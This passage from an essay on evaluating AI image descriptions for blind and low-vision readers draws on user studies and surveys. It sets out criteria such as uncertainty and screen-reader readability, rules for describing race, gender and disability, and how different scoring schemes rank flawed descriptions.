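In the remaining 25% of comparisons they had no preference. (The paper's breakdown of the 92 cases implies 71 and 57 answered questions, a negligible discrepancy.) For some of the unanswered questions, the descriptions contained mistakes. One photo showed a thermostat set to 75 degrees, but the two descriptions put it at 77 and 73.

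The result is encouraging but limited. No blind person judged the descriptions. VizWiz has been public since 2018, so the model may have been trained on its photographs. When the researchers preferred the unguided description, it was often because that description gave more information, for example about problems with the photo.

The method is at least as useful as the result. An evaluator can hide a real question from the system, then give the rater only the description and ask them to answer the question. The evaluator can then judge the description's usefulness by whether the answer is right, and the rater doesn't have to imagine what a blind person might want.

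Real questions also help settle which facts should come first. Maryland participants mostly wanted an overview before the details. One photographed a large restaurant menu, and the app kept missing whole sections. She wanted it to list the sections first and then ask which one she wanted. But the right opening depends on the task. A woman looking for her TV remote wanted to know only that it wasn't in the picture, so she could take the next photo. Another, looking for soup, asked whether there were any cups of liquid near the box, because she didn't want to spill them. When a reader is about to reach for something, the description should mention a hot pan or a full glass early, even if it has nothing to do with the question.

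### Descriptions that sound too sure

Researchers were worried about blind people's trust in descriptions well before the current models. In *Understanding Blind People's Experiences with Computer-Generated Captions of Social Media Images*, MacLeod, Bennett and colleagues (2017) first observed six blind and visually impaired people going through tweets with automatic captions. When a caption didn't fit the tweet, participants tended to imagine a detail that reconciled the two. The researchers then varied the wording of captions in an online experiment with 100 blind and visually impaired people. Participants were more likely to blame the caption for a mismatch if the wording stressed that it might be wrong, and more likely to assume that a detail was missing if the wording stressed that it was probably right. Nagarajan (2026), in *CANVAS*, still cites the study as a reason to signal uncertainty.

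Descriptions have since improved, and trust has risen with them. In their diary study, Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues recorded average trust of 3.76 out of 5. In the team's earlier study, which used an older captioning model, average trust was 2.43 on a four-point scale, and only 32% of the descriptions matched how a person would describe the scene. Those poor descriptions gave people reason to doubt them. The newer app described photos well, but 35% of its answers about text and graphics were wrong, with mistakes that are hard to notice, such as a wrong cooking time or 100 mg in place of 200 mg.

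The largest recent survey comes from the American Foundation for the Blind (AFB), a US nonprofit. Hanuschock and Silverman (2026), in *Innovation for Access*, analyze answers from 622 people who use AI to describe pictures or read text aloud, 290 of them blind or with low vision. Of these 290, 93% used it to read text, 51% used it at least once a day, and 21% said a mistake had hurt them, compared with 9% of sighted users. One person photographed a tube of skin cream and heard the instruction "chew 4 tablets 2 times per day".

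Some of that gap must come from how often people use the tools, since only 9% of sighted users used them daily. Blind users also rely on them for riskier tasks, such as reading medicine labels and tax forms. The 21% is still probably too low as a measure of harm, because people can't report errors they don't notice, such as a wrong dose that sounds right. The person with the skin cream noticed the mistake because the answer was absurd, as did a woman in the Maryland study who asked for the expiration date on a bag of salad and heard "February 2024".

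In the full survey of 1,735 US adults, reported in *The AI Quagmire* (Silverman, Whistler and colleagues, 2026), disabled users rated AI descriptions as more accurate than nondisabled users did, but rated AI captions of speech as less accurate. The AFB researchers see this as another sign that errors go unnoticed. They think disabled people catch errors in captions more easily than errors in descriptions. The evidence for that is thin, because many of the disabled users could check for errors themselves. Of the 458 who used descriptions, 168 could see, and of the 527 who used captions, 473 could hear.

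Firmer evidence comes from *Misfitting With AI* (Alharbi, Lor and colleagues, 2024), a study of how 26 blind people check AI output, which found errors that may be difficult to verify without sight. Participants used their other senses or asked a sighted person, but models give them little warning of when to check. *When AI sounds certain, blind users have to trust it* (Hildebrandt, 2026) reports on research in which AI systems got many tasks right but often gave no sign when they were guessing.

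Nagarajan had three models describe 50 well-known artworks and counted words of doubt, such as "seems" and "appears". At most 10% of any model's descriptions contained one. This is weaker evidence than it looks because the prompt asked for "vivid" text, there is little to doubt in a famous painting, and "seems" can describe a painting's mood as well as uncertainty.

The amount of hedging isn't a good measure. Facebook's "may contain" put the same doubt on every item in the list, so readers could not tell which one to check. A useful warning identifies the fact in doubt and, where possible, gives the reason.

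### Photographs that the software can't read

Arielle Silverman, the AFB's research director, has only ever had light perception. In the AccessWorld podcast episode *New AFB AI Report on Assistive Tech* (2026), she said that she had tried several apps but had never been able to reliably take photos that AI could interpret. She is used to touching things, and finds it hard to judge how high and at what angle to hold a phone above an object. Aaron Preece, a co-host who is also blind, remembered Be My AI inventing things about a picture, while another AI, given the same kind of picture, responded that the writing was at an angle and not visible.

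In the Maryland study, failures often occurred because the text or object the user needed was missing from the photo or unreadable, especially on packaging. Taking more photos solved 66% of these cases, but one woman took three photos of a razor's box without getting the instructions into the frame. The app tended to give stock advice, such as holding the camera steady or making sure the room was well lit, when the object was actually cut off or out of focus. Blind respondents to the AFB survey asked instead for directions, such as to move the phone left or right. One totally blind respondent wanted the phone to turn on its flashlight automatically.

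An evaluation can test for this only if it includes bad photographs. COCO's pictures are the kind that sighted people take. If the test images include no blurred labels, a system never has to indicate that it can't read one, and its perfect score on this criterion would be as meaningless as THumB's zeros for inclusive language. VizWiz is a better source because its photographs come from blind people.

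### Text for the ear

People using a screen reader hear a description in order, while sighted readers can skip to the useful part. Gonzalez Penuela, Arias-Russi and Capriles got Be My AI to output its instructions, several of which concern listening. The app must begin its first description with a noun phrase where that is natural, so the listener learns at once what the picture shows. It must put each list item on a new line, give its messages no titles, and avoid markdown, which uses symbols such as asterisks to mark bold type, because a screen reader may speak the symbols aloud.

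Readability formulas are a poor substitute for such rules. Nagarajan used the Flesch Reading Ease score, which combines sentence length and word length and gives easier text a higher score. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 49.95 and GPT-5 Mini scored 49.47, even though GPT-5 Mini's sentences averaged 28 words and Gemini's 19, because GPT-5 Mini used shorter words. A listener who has to keep a 28-word sentence in mind may well find it harder, and Nagarajan points out that the formula measures reading difficulty, not listening difficulty. Raters should judge this criterion with a screen reader on and the text hidden.

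### Seven criteria with examples

The table turns these needs into questions that a rater can answer with yes or no. The images and texts are invented.

| Criterion | Image and reader | Passes | Fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fits the context: does the text give what this page or task calls for? | Man in a jacket on a beach, on a clothing shop's page | "Navy waxed jacket, hip length, with a corduroy collar and two flap pockets." | "A man stands on a beach at sunset, looking out to sea." |
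| Answers the likely question: could the reader now act or decide? | Back of a soup carton, photographed by someone on a low-salt diet | "Nutrition label for tomato soup. One serving has 1.2 grams of salt." | "A carton with printed text lies on a wooden counter." |
| Important things first: does the most useful or urgent fact come at the start? | A stove, photographed by someone about to leave the house | "The front left burner is on. A kettle stands at the back of the stove." | "A kettle stands at the back of the stove. The front left burner is on." |
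| Length: is every part worth this reader's time, with nothing needed left out? | Front of a shirt, photographed by someone in a hurry to go out | "White shirt with no visible stains." | "White shirt with no visible stains, on a wooden hanger against a beige wall, with soft light from the left." |
| States uncertainty: does the text say which fact is in doubt? | Box of tablets with a smudged label | "Box of tablets. The strength looks like 200 mg, but the first digit is smudged, so check it." | "Box of tablets, 200 mg." |
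| Reports a bad photo: does the text say what is missing and how to fix it? | Yogurt pot with its lid out of the frame | "Strawberry yogurt. The lid, where the date may be, is cut off at the top. Move the phone back." | "Strawberry yogurt, best before March 12." |
| Readable by ear: can a listener follow it at the first hearing? | Café menu with three sandwiches | "Three sandwiches. Cheese, 4 dollars. Ham, 5 dollars. Egg, 4 dollars." | The same prices as a grid, with asterisks for bold type that a screen reader may speak aloud |

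Precision and recall would miss several of these faults. The two descriptions of the stove contain the same facts, and the failing description of the shirt would score higher on recall than the passing one because it covers more of the picture.

A rater can't apply the first four criteria without a note on who the reader is and where the reader meets the image. To apply the uncertainty criterion to a smudged label, someone has to know what the label really says, because a rater who guesses 200 mg along with the model will see nothing wrong. The test set also needs some sharp labels, so that a system can't pass by telling everyone to check everything.

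### Where the needs conflict

The length of descriptions causes the most trouble. Two women were using the same app to find something. One, looking for the exit in the Maryland lab, said she liked having more information about what was around her, while the other, looking for her TV remote at home, found the extra information a nuisance. One man suggested a "hurry button" that would cut a reply to the bare minimum.

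A rough calculation shows why no single length suits both women. Suppose a detail takes *t* seconds to hear, the chance that the reader wants it is *p*, and asking for it separately would take *T* seconds. Including the detail costs every reader *t* seconds. Leaving it out costs *pT* seconds on average, because only some readers will have to ask. The detail is worth including when

$$pT > t, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p > \frac{t}{T}$$

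At 200 words a minute, a ten-word detail takes 3 seconds to hear. If dictating a follow-up question and hearing the answer takes 20 seconds, the description should include that detail when the chance that the reader wants it is above 15%. For someone whose screen reader runs at 400 words a minute, the detail takes 1.5 seconds and the threshold falls to 7.5%, so the ideal description of the same picture is longer.

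Alt text changes the calculation again, because someone reading a web page usually has nobody to ask. *T* might then be the time it takes to find a sighted person, which makes many more details worth including. Wrong answers were also common enough in the diary study that a follow-up question risks misleading the reader as well as taking time. A medicine's dose should therefore be in the first description almost regardless of *p*, with a warning if the label is hard to read.

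A word limit doesn't determine what a description covers. Nagarajan prompted for descriptions of at most 90 words that included colors, textures, mood and atmosphere. All 150 descriptions kept to the limit, so a rater who checked only length would have passed them all. They all mentioned color, but the prompt didn't mention layout, and only 16–18% used words for it, such as "left" or "background". Polling readers won't produce a single right length either. Nagarajan cites a study by An and colleagues in which blind and low-vision people varied widely in whether they thought the same kind of description was concise or detailed enough, and didn't consistently prefer any one model.

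Several Maryland participants asked for an overview first and details on request, which eases the conflict in an app. This works less well in alt text, which has to give everything at once unless the author also supplies a longer description. Even in an app, readers have to know there is more to ask about. The woman with the restaurant menu couldn't have asked about a section the app had left out.

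Readers also disagree about how to describe position, depending on what they want from the description. Be My AI tended to give an object's position within the picture, such as "top left of the image". Maryland participants who were trying to find an object had little use for that and wanted its position relative to their hand or to a landmark they knew. But Preece, on the podcast, enjoyed hearing how the parts of a photograph fill the frame, such as where a tree's branches reach toward the edges.

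Readers are similarly divided on tone. One Maryland participant, who had seen the app leave out content it classed as inappropriate, wanted everything visible described as neutrally as possible. For museums, Nagarajan cites research that favors personal interpretation and comparisons to touch and sound, so that blind visitors can enjoy a painting as art. The right tone depends partly on context, since few people want a personal interpretation of a medicine label.

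Blind readers can want different levels of detail. One man who had lost his sight later in life wanted to know the exact shade of blue of his clothes, while a woman who had been blind from birth was content with broad colors such as black and red. "Light steel blue shirt" is more useful to him than "blue shirt", but the extra words may only be a distraction for her. If a rater's instructions specify only "a blind reader", two careful raters could have different people in mind and score the same description differently, with neither making a mistake.

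## Setting rules for describing race, gender and disability

Raters can't score wording for respect until someone has decided what counts as a fault. Suppose a conference website shows a speaker with dark skin and short gray hair, standing at a lectern with a white cane. An evaluator could ask for any of these descriptions:

| Rule | Description of the speaker |
|---|---|
| Leave the trait out | "A speaker stands at a lectern." |
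| Use appearance language | "A speaker with dark skin, short gray hair and a white cane stands at a lectern." |
| Use identity language only if confirmed | "Grace Cole, a blind Black woman, stands at a lectern." |
| State what a sighted viewer would assume | "A speaker who appears to be a blind Black woman stands at a lectern." |

If Grace Cole is a blind Black woman, all four descriptions are true, so they score equally on precision. The three longer ones would score higher on recall only if someone has listed race, gender and disability among the important features of the picture.

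### When readers want to know

In *It's Complicated*, Bennett, Gleason and colleagues (2021) interviewed 25 screen reader users from groups that descriptions often get wrong, for 60 to 90 minutes each, about how to describe race, gender and disability. Seventeen were Black, Indigenous or other people of color, 11 were non-binary or transgender, and three were in both groups. Nineteen knew of times when other people had misrepresented them, usually by getting their race or gender wrong, and 13 of the 19 said it had affected them badly. Those 13 included nine of the 11 non-binary and transgender participants but only four of the 17 people of color.

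Participants especially wanted to know about other people's appearance in four situations:

| Situation | Participants | What happened to one of them |
|---|---|---|
| Identity is the topic of conversation | 19 | A Black DeafBlind man disagreed online with an activist, who told him he was being typical of a man talking to a woman. He hadn't known her gender. |
| Learning who appears in the media | 13 | A woman with wavy, frizzy hair couldn't tell whether hair products were meant for people with hair like hers. |
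| Reading a room, to judge how open to be and to find people like themselves | 12 | An Indian woman learned only by chance that a coworker was Black, and regretted the conversations they might have had earlier. |
| Looking for a particular perspective | 10 | A woman had to search blogs and websites to find out whether a business had a Black woman as its owner. |

(The paper's running text swaps the 13 and the 12.) Bennett found the participants through her own contacts in the blind community, especially leaders of activist groups, and the team acknowledges that these participants were probably more comfortable talking about identity than most people. A random sample of blind readers might give quite different counts.

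The same people disclosed much less about themselves. Of the 22 who posted photographs at least once a month, only three regularly mentioned their race, gender and disabilities, though not every time. The other 19 mostly assumed that their friends knew what they looked like. However, 11 of them said they would consider describing their appearance in a photograph for the general public, and 16 would consider it if they were speaking about their race, gender or disability. A trait is therefore more likely to be relevant on a public page about discrimination than in a family album, even when the photograph is the same.

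Several participants didn't want every description to mention appearance. A sighted person may look at a photograph without paying much attention to anyone's race, but a listener can't avoid noticing it when it is mentioned. Some worried that constant mentions would encourage prejudice among blind readers or pressure minorities to reveal more than they wanted to.

It also matters whether a describer mentions a trait for everyone. For the dissertation *The Who and How of Image Accessibility in Practice*, Edwards (2023) worked with 25 disabled people on alt text for a set of cartoon avatars from Google. One participant, a woman of color, had noticed that books always mention the skin color of characters of color and never that of white characters. She wanted alt text to give skin tone for everybody or for nobody. A rater can test for this by imagining a white person in the same photograph and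 asking whether the description would still mention skin color.

### Leaving the trait out

When Facebook introduced automatic alt text in 2016, it left out gender. Hanley, Barocas and colleagues (2021), in *Computer Vision and Conflicting Values*, reconstructed the company's policy from its research paper, its website and press coverage. Facebook had 30 people identify the prominent things in a sample of users' photographs and took the 200 most common as candidate tags. It then removed 103 of them, including "man", "woman", "young" and "happy". The researchers who built the system argued that gender is "more complex, personal, and culture-dependent" than a photograph can show. In 2020, Google's Cloud Vision service similarly replaced "man" and "woman" with labels such as "person".

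The main argument for leaving a trait out is that mistakes about race, gender or disability do more harm than other mistakes. A blind reader can't check a label against the picture and may repeat the mistake to the person's friends. Facebook's researchers, mindful of an incident in which Google's photo software tagged Black people as gorillas, set their system to show a tag only when it was at least 80% confident, or 98% for a few sensitive concepts. A company representative told reporters that race would need much higher confidence than usual. Even a 98% threshold leaves many errors at Facebook's size. Users were uploading some 350 million photographs a day, so if 1% of them got a sensitive tag and 2% of those tags were wrong, the system would make 70,000 mistakes daily.

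The argument for describing race, gender or disability is that sighted people can see the trait and blind people are entitled to know what sighted people know. Cooper Hewitt, a design museum in New York, takes this view and warns its writers that an instinct for political correctness can lead them to withhold information. Sina Bahram, an accessibility consultant who advised the museum, calls avoiding a subject because it is difficult "implicit censorship".

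Leaving these details out also leaves readers to guess them. Six of Bennett and colleagues' participants sometimes described their own appearance on social media or before speaking at events, partly because they thought people assume that everyone is white, cisgender (having the gender assigned to them at birth) and without a disability until told otherwise. Facebook's list left out "man" and "woman" but kept "beard" and "jewelry", so readers could still guess gender.

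Hanley and colleagues think software should not mention a trait just because it is confident enough, since confidence addresses only one of three uncertainties. The first is whether the software has read the picture correctly. The second is whether the category has a fixed meaning and can be seen in a picture, which is the difficulty with race and gender. The third is whether the trait matters to this reader on this page. For example, software can recognize a wheelchair reliably, and people agree on what a wheelchair is, but mentioning it may still draw attention to a disability that has nothing to do with why the photograph is there.

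### Describing what is visible

Bennett and colleagues interviewed 25 people, and 24 thought that concrete visual details were more appropriate than identity labels when the describer can't confirm how someone identifies. Two interviewees, who help run Facebook groups where members write image descriptions, recommended describing skin tone and hairstyle instead of race, clothes and accessories instead of gender, and a cane or other equipment instead of disability.

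Cooper Hewitt and the Museum of Contemporary Art (MCA) in Chicago, the two museums that Hanley and colleagues studied, both tell their writers to use terms such as "light-skinned" and "dark-skinned", and to name a race or ethnicity only when it is known. Cooper Hewitt also recommends the emoji skin-tone scale. Bahram reasons that skin color can be seen, but ethnicity has to be inferred.

About a third of Edwards's participants mentioned naming equipment as an alternative to labelling a disability. One visually impaired woman explained that calling a stranger blind based on a picture suggests that blind people look a certain way, which many of them find insulting. Mentioning the person's white cane avoids this, and readers who know what the cane is for get the same clue as a sighted person.

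There is a good argument for this rule on behalf of both the person pictured and blind readers. The person remains free to choose a label or use none, and blind readers can draw their own conclusions, as sighted people do. Hanley and colleagues add that those conclusions stay private, whereas the person described may see a label in the text.

There are serious objections to skin-tone terms, though. Some of Bennett's participants of color feared that "light" and "dark" feed colorism, prejudice based on shades of skin. One man, Hoang, found skin-tone words useful but ambiguous, and asked what "medium skin tone" could mean to someone who has never perceived color. One of Edwards's participants similarly said that "appears to be African American" told him far more than "medium dark skin tone". Readers may also wrongly take "light skin" to mean white.

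Two of Bennett's participants went further and thought that a sighted describer who has made an assumption about someone's identity should share it with the reader, because leaving it out withholds information. Since 24 of the 25 participants had said that concrete details were more appropriate, at least one of these two must have held both views. The views can be compatible, since someone can prefer careful wording for a photograph of themselves and still resent it when trying to find out who is in somebody else's.

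Hanley and colleagues doubt that the rule avoids the dilemma. Sighted people guess at identity from many small cues, some of which they couldn't put into words, and a description has room for only a few. If the text includes "person" and "red nail polish", the nail polish becomes the reader's only evidence about gender. "Long hair" may suggest something different when it appears next to "guitar". So whoever picks the details still steers the reader toward a conclusion.

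They also question whether anyone can describe looks without using social categories. If everyone's skin were much the same color, people might have no need for words for skin tone. Describers mention skin tone, eye shape and nose size because people already use these features to sort one another into groups. This is a good reason not to treat appearance language as neutral, but a weaker reason to abandon it, because "dark skin" is usually accurate even when a race label would be wrong.

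Familiar terms can also be misunderstood. A sighted woman in Edwards's study, who didn't know that "white cane" is the name of the tool, asked why a description used the term when part of the cane was green. Another participant preferred "service dog" to "a dog wearing a harness" because many dogs wear harnesses. A rule to describe visible details shouldn't stop describers from naming things they recognize.

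### Using identity language once it is confirmed

Participants in the Bennett study always wanted others to describe them in the words they used for themselves. They thought describers should ask people they know, and that the gender on someone's social media profile was an acceptable substitute for asking. Under Edwards's guidelines, a describer should first ask the person, then look for how they have described themselves in public, then ask someone close to them. If none of these gives an answer, the describer should treat the person as a stranger.

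Bennett and colleagues illustrate this with a photograph of someone walking down a neighborhood street in a face mask, with one hand in a pocket and the other on a cane. The person has a short mohawk and wears a jacket, shorts, tennis shoes and glasses. Only the opening phrase of the description changes:

| Who is reading | What the describer knows | Opening phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Strangers | How the person identifies | "A Black, disabled, non-binary person" |
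| Strangers | Only what the picture shows | "A person with darker skin" |
| People who know the person well | The person's name | "Leila" |

The first version follows the person's own preferences, including word order. The second describes Leila's skin as darker, which seems to assume a lighter norm. A careful rater might ask what it is darker than, and "a person with dark skin" avoids the problem. The third can leave out race, gender and disability because these readers already know them. If the picture were promoting a film or an album, the researchers would give both the name and the description, so that blind people could learn who appears in the media.

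Museums differ in how much confirmation they require before a writer states someone's gender. MCA allows it when gender is "clearly evident and verifiable", and Cooper Hewitt when it is "clearly performed and/or verifiable". Because of the "or", a writer following Cooper Hewitt's rule can call a stranger in a ball gown a woman, while MCA's rule would require further evidence. Hanley and colleagues note that Cooper Hewitt's sample descriptions use gender throughout.

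Confirming how someone identifies takes time, and may be impossible for an old or anonymous photograph. A model can sometimes confirm an identity from the text around a picture, but never from the picture alone, however accurate its guesses. Self-descriptions also change. One of Bennett's participants, a transgender woman, was still exploring her gender and didn't know how she would eventually identify.

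Knowing something about a person also doesn't give someone permission to publish it. Some of the transgender participants had told only certain people about their gender, and they wanted control over who could read what. A friend who writes "Sam, a trans man" under a group photograph may harm Sam even if he uses those words at home.

Naming the people in an image doesn't fully replace describing them. Hanley and colleagues considered using face recognition to supply names on social networks, as Facebook had begun to do for users who opted in, but found that it wouldn't help much. A name means something only to readers who have heard of the person, and even a close friend may want to know about a new hair color. People could also be forced to choose between submitting to face recognition and having software describe them in words they wouldn't use, even if they dislike both options. Cooper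 Hewitt tells its writers to both name and describe recognizable people, and its sample text for a portrait of Michelle Obama includes her name and skin tone.

### Saying what a sighted viewer would assume

The two participants who objected to withheld information were in effect asking for this rule. It gives blind readers, in very few words, the same quick impression a sighted person forms. Some non-binary and transgender participants in the same study also wanted describers to state their gender, as long as it was correct, because they felt recognized when a stranger guessed right.

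The problem is that software can guess a person's gender and age wrong. One participant, Creo, who is neither a man nor a woman, had tried Microsoft's Seeing AI app on photographs of themself. It sometimes described a 35-year-old woman and sometimes a 50-year-old man. Creo found this both funny and frustrating, and others used the app's age guesses as a party game. Another participant, Tracey, saw the prospect of software regularly getting their gender wrong as one more insult, this time from a technology that was supposed to help.

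More recent users of Be My AI have had the same mixed experience. Participants in *Beyond Visual Perception* liked the app's detailed descriptions of people's appearance, which included gender, age and sometimes ethnicity, such as "East Asian". But eight of them had had problems with accuracy or sensitivity. In one case the app got a person's gender wrong, apparently because it mistook a hidden ponytail for cropped hair, and in another it had trouble with a woman with short hair.

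Hedging helps a little. Several people in Edwards's study suggested "appears to be a woman", and Edwards's guidelines allow a hedged guess when listing the visible details would make the text much longer or harder to follow. A hedge shows that nobody has checked, but it still labels the person shown, and it means less if every description has one. Facebook tried showing its confidence in each tag, but users found the numbers cumbersome and hard to interpret, so the company put "Image may contain" at the start instead.

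### What AI products do now

Bennett and colleagues asked their participants whether software should describe people's race, gender and disability, given that this could improve access but the descriptions might be biased. Six favored releasing such descriptions and improving them over time. Nine thought companies shouldn't release them yet but hoped they would later. Ten doubted that the technology was appropriate, given how much discrimination already exists and how companies had used people's data.

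Nineteen of the 25 participants opposed an immediate release, although most had started out excited about AI descriptions. The interviewers may have influenced the answers by bringing up cases of AI bias with anyone who hadn't, but 15 participants had mentioned such cases unprompted. One participant worried about having to unlearn a wrong first impression when a sighted person later corrected it. Another objected to knowingly giving blind people biased information on the grounds that it was better than nothing.

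Almost all participants agreed on two conditions for AI descriptions. Twenty-four wanted the descriptions to use appearance language, and 24 wanted the people shown to control how software describes them, including by opting out. A rater can check the wording by reading the description, but has to ask the company whether people can opt out. Bennett and colleagues recommended against releasing AI descriptions of appearance. They suggested that software help human describers instead, for example by prompting them to consider what they actually know about the person.

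Companies have gone ahead, with restrictions that mostly concern naming people. OpenAI began working with Be My Eyes in March 2023, according to its *GPTV System Card* (2023), the safety document for the model behind the first version of Be My AI. OpenAI described the model's refusals to answer questions about people as "fairly broad but imperfect" and planned more precise handling of identity and protected characteristics. Anthropic tells developers, in documentation from 2025, that its Claude models will refuse to name people in images. Such a model would need the names from the surrounding news story to write W3C's alt text for the summit handshake.

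Be My Eyes has a broader restriction. Its help page *Using Be My AI*, online in August 2026, says the app can describe pictures with faces but can't identify the people or give detailed information about them. This seems inconsistent with the label "East Asian" and the estimated ages in the 2025 study. The app may have changed since, or its makers may mean something narrower by "detailed". Evaluators need to test what a product writes rather than rely on its published policy.

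The policy also depends on where the user lives. In Illinois, Be My AI doesn't describe faces, because a state law on biometric data has led to expensive lawsuits against other companies. Be My Eyes believes that its descriptions don't break the law but has chosen to be cautious. Blind users in Illinois therefore aren't told even whether someone is smiling or frowning, which has nothing to do with race, gender or disability. The company acknowledges in *Image to Text AI and Blurred Faces* that its users want to know as much as possible about the world, including faces. For those users, leaving out a person's face is a serious fault.

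### Words for disability

A describer who has confirmed a disability and has a reason to mention it still has to choose between person-first language ("a person with a disability") and identity-first language ("a disabled person" or "a blind woman"). People who prefer person-first language often want to assert their humanity before anything else, because others have treated disabled people as less than human. People who prefer identity-first language regard disability as a legitimate part of who they are and see no need to distance themselves from it.

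One person can hold both preferences. Taylor, a participant in the Bennett study, was proud to be blind and autistic but would have accepted a cure for chronic illness at once, and so talked about each disability differently. Another participant, Kai, called herself blind but was careful about using the word with people new to sight loss, who might not be comfortable with it.

Edwards found that 15 of the 25 participants had specific preferences about language for their own disability. One woman felt that medical terms didn't describe her, because people with her condition all look different. Two said they felt closer to the blind community than to a broader "disability" community. A deaf man hesitated to claim a label because he didn't fully share the pride attached to it. Of the 16 who wrote descriptions of themselves, only three mentioned a disability, and one of those included a psychological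 condition that a photograph couldn't show.

A rubric that penalized either word order would therefore penalize wording that some people use for themselves. Edwards's examples of acceptable wording include both "Autistic person" and "person with cerebral palsy". It makes sense to penalize the order only when the evaluator knows the person's preference and the description doesn't match it. When the preference is unknown, "uses a wheelchair" or "holds a white cane" avoids the choice. "Wheelchair user" does too, but it implies regular use.

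Some wording is a fault regardless of order. For example, Edwards's guidelines rule out "confined to a wheelchair" and calling a person of color "ethnic". Raters also need to watch for claims about character that the image doesn't support, such as calling someone brave. *Auditing Disability Representation in Vision-Language Models* (2026) includes a prompt that tells models to avoid "assumptions, stereotypes or character judgments" when describing someone who may have a disability.

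### A decision table for raters

When a trait hasn't been confirmed, describing how the person appears has the widest support in the evidence. The person's own words for the trait are better when they are available. Either kind of description can be out of place if the trait doesn't matter to the reader. A rater can apply these rules by answering three questions about each trait.

A trait is relevant if it is part of the reason the image is on the page, or if the reader needs to know it for what they came to do. Raters already need a note about the reader and the page to judge whether a description fits its context. That note should explain why the image is there and what the reader came to do.

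*Is anything visible that bears on it?* Skin tone and a white cane are visible, but race and blindness are not.

A label for race, gender or disability is confirmed only if the person has used it in public or agreed to it for this description. Neither a rater's certainty nor a model's confidence counts as confirmation.

The examples use the speaker at the lectern, and the last two add a condition that doesn't show in the photograph.

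| Relevant? | Something visible? | Confirmed? | Wording | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Either | Either | Leave the trait out | Page about hiring the lecture hall: "A speaker stands at a lectern." |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | The person's own words, with visible details if they help | Panel on race and disability, with biographies: "Grace Cole, a blind Black woman with short gray hair, stands at a lectern." |
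| Yes | Yes | No | Appearance language | The same panel without biographies: "A speaker with dark skin, short gray hair and a white cane stands at a lectern." |
| Yes | No | Yes | The person's own words | Talk on living with epilepsy, by a speaker whose biography mentions having it: "Grace Cole, who has epilepsy, stands at a lectern." |
| Yes | No | No | Leave the trait out | The same talk without a biography: "A speaker stands at a lectern." |

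A description can state a person's race, gender or disability without support, or omit these details when they are relevant. For example, "A blind Black woman" is an inclusive-language fault if no biography supports it, while "A speaker stands at a lectern" is an accessibility fault on the page about the panel because it leaves out relevant details. Raters should record the two types of fault separately.

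Blind readers are most likely to disagree with the first row. Eleven of Bennett and colleagues' participants often wondered what people looked like and felt the information should be available to anyone who wanted it, though all but one were generally embarrassed to ask. An app can leave the trait out of its first description and give it when the user asks, so the user doesn't have to ask another person. The answer should follow the other four rows, since the user's question has made the trait relevant. Alt text can't answer follow-up questions, so an evaluator who is unsure whether a trait is relevant has more reason to accept a brief mention of skin tone or a cane.

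Gender needs a separate decision because it is hard to avoid in English. A describer can easily write a paragraph about someone without mentioning race, but not without choosing between "he", "she" and "they". Applying the table strictly would also fail many ordinary captions. For example, "A woman standing behind a counter at a donut shop" got full marks for precision in THumB, but "woman" would count as a fault because nobody confirmed the gender of the person in the COCO photograph.

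That is the right result under MCA's rule, but the caption could pass under Cooper Hewitt's. For photographs of strangers, a workable compromise is to accept "woman" or "man" where the person's presentation is clear and require "person" where it isn't. Misgendering someone whose gender is known should count as a serious fault, given how many of the non-binary and transgender participants it had hurt. It also helps to have raters mark every unconfirmed gender word, even the ones they accept, so that an evaluator who later adopts the stricter rule can recalculate the results without having the descriptions reread.

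## Turning the criteria into scores

Once raters know what counts as a fault, the evaluator has to decide how much each fault lowers a description's score, and that decision can change which description ranks highest.

Suppose a photograph shows a speaker in a wheelchair giving a talk. It illustrates an article about access to public transport, so the wheelchair is relevant, but the article doesn't give the speaker's own words for their disability. Three systems describe the photograph:

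| | Description | Precision | Recall | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demeaning | "Confined to a wheelchair, bravely gives a talk" | 4 | 5 | Nothing in the picture shows bravery |
| Vague | "A person gives a talk" | 5 | 3 | Leaves out the wheelchair |
| Neutral | "A person in a wheelchair gives a talk" | 5 | 5 | No fault |

Raters who extended THumB's inclusive-language rule to disability might take off 0.5 for "confined". They would not deduct again for "bravely", which has already lowered the precision score by a point. The demeaning description then scores (4 + 5)/2 − 0.5 = 4.0, and the vague one scores (5 + 3)/2 = 4.0, so the totals alone don't show which description is demeaning.

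An evaluator can account for respectful wording in four main ways: a penalty, a weighted criterion, a gate, and a separate count of faults. The table also includes a cap, which is a milder gate, and a rubric with no criterion for respect.

| How the rubric treats respect | Demeaning | Vague | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| No criterion | 4.5 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| Penalty of 0.5 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| Penalty of 2 | 2.5 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
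| Weighted criterion, one fifth of the total | 3.8 | 4.2 | 5.0 |
| Cap at 3 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| Gate | Fail | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| Separate count | 4.5, with two wording faults | 4.0, with one omission | 5.0, no faults |

The neutral description ranks first under every scheme. The schemes differ only in how they rank the two flawed descriptions, so the choice of scheme affects which flaw developers learn to avoid.

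### Penalties and weighted criteria

Penalties are common in current rubrics. *An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation* (2026) uses rubrics for research answers in which 415 of 3,934 criteria, about 11%, carry negative weights. In its worked example, the penalties lower an answer's score from 83.3 to 33.3 out of 100.

For a weighted criterion, the rater scores respect from 1 to 5, and that score makes up a share *w* of the total. In the table, the demeaning description gets 1 for respect and the other two get 5, with *w* set to one fifth. This looks unlike a penalty, but it ranks descriptions in the same way. If *d* is the number of points a description loses on the respect scale, the total is

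$$(1-w)\,\frac{P+R}{2} + w\,(5-d)$$

Dividing by 1 − *w* and dropping the constant term doesn't affect the ranking, and leaves

$$\frac{P+R}{2} - \frac{w}{1-w}\,d$$

With *w* at one fifth, the four points that the demeaning description lost are equivalent to a penalty of 1. With *w* at one third, where respect, precision and recall count equally, they are equivalent to a penalty of 2. With *w* below one ninth, the demeaning description scores higher than the vague one, so a rubric that gives respect 10% of the marks ranks the demeaning description first.

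Either way, as in THumB, accuracy can offset disrespectful wording. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes the same weakness in rubrics that developers use to train language models, where a response that misses a critical criterion can recover the lost reward by meeting easier ones. Training on such a total rewards a captioning model for adding true details about the lectern without strongly pushing it to drop "confined".

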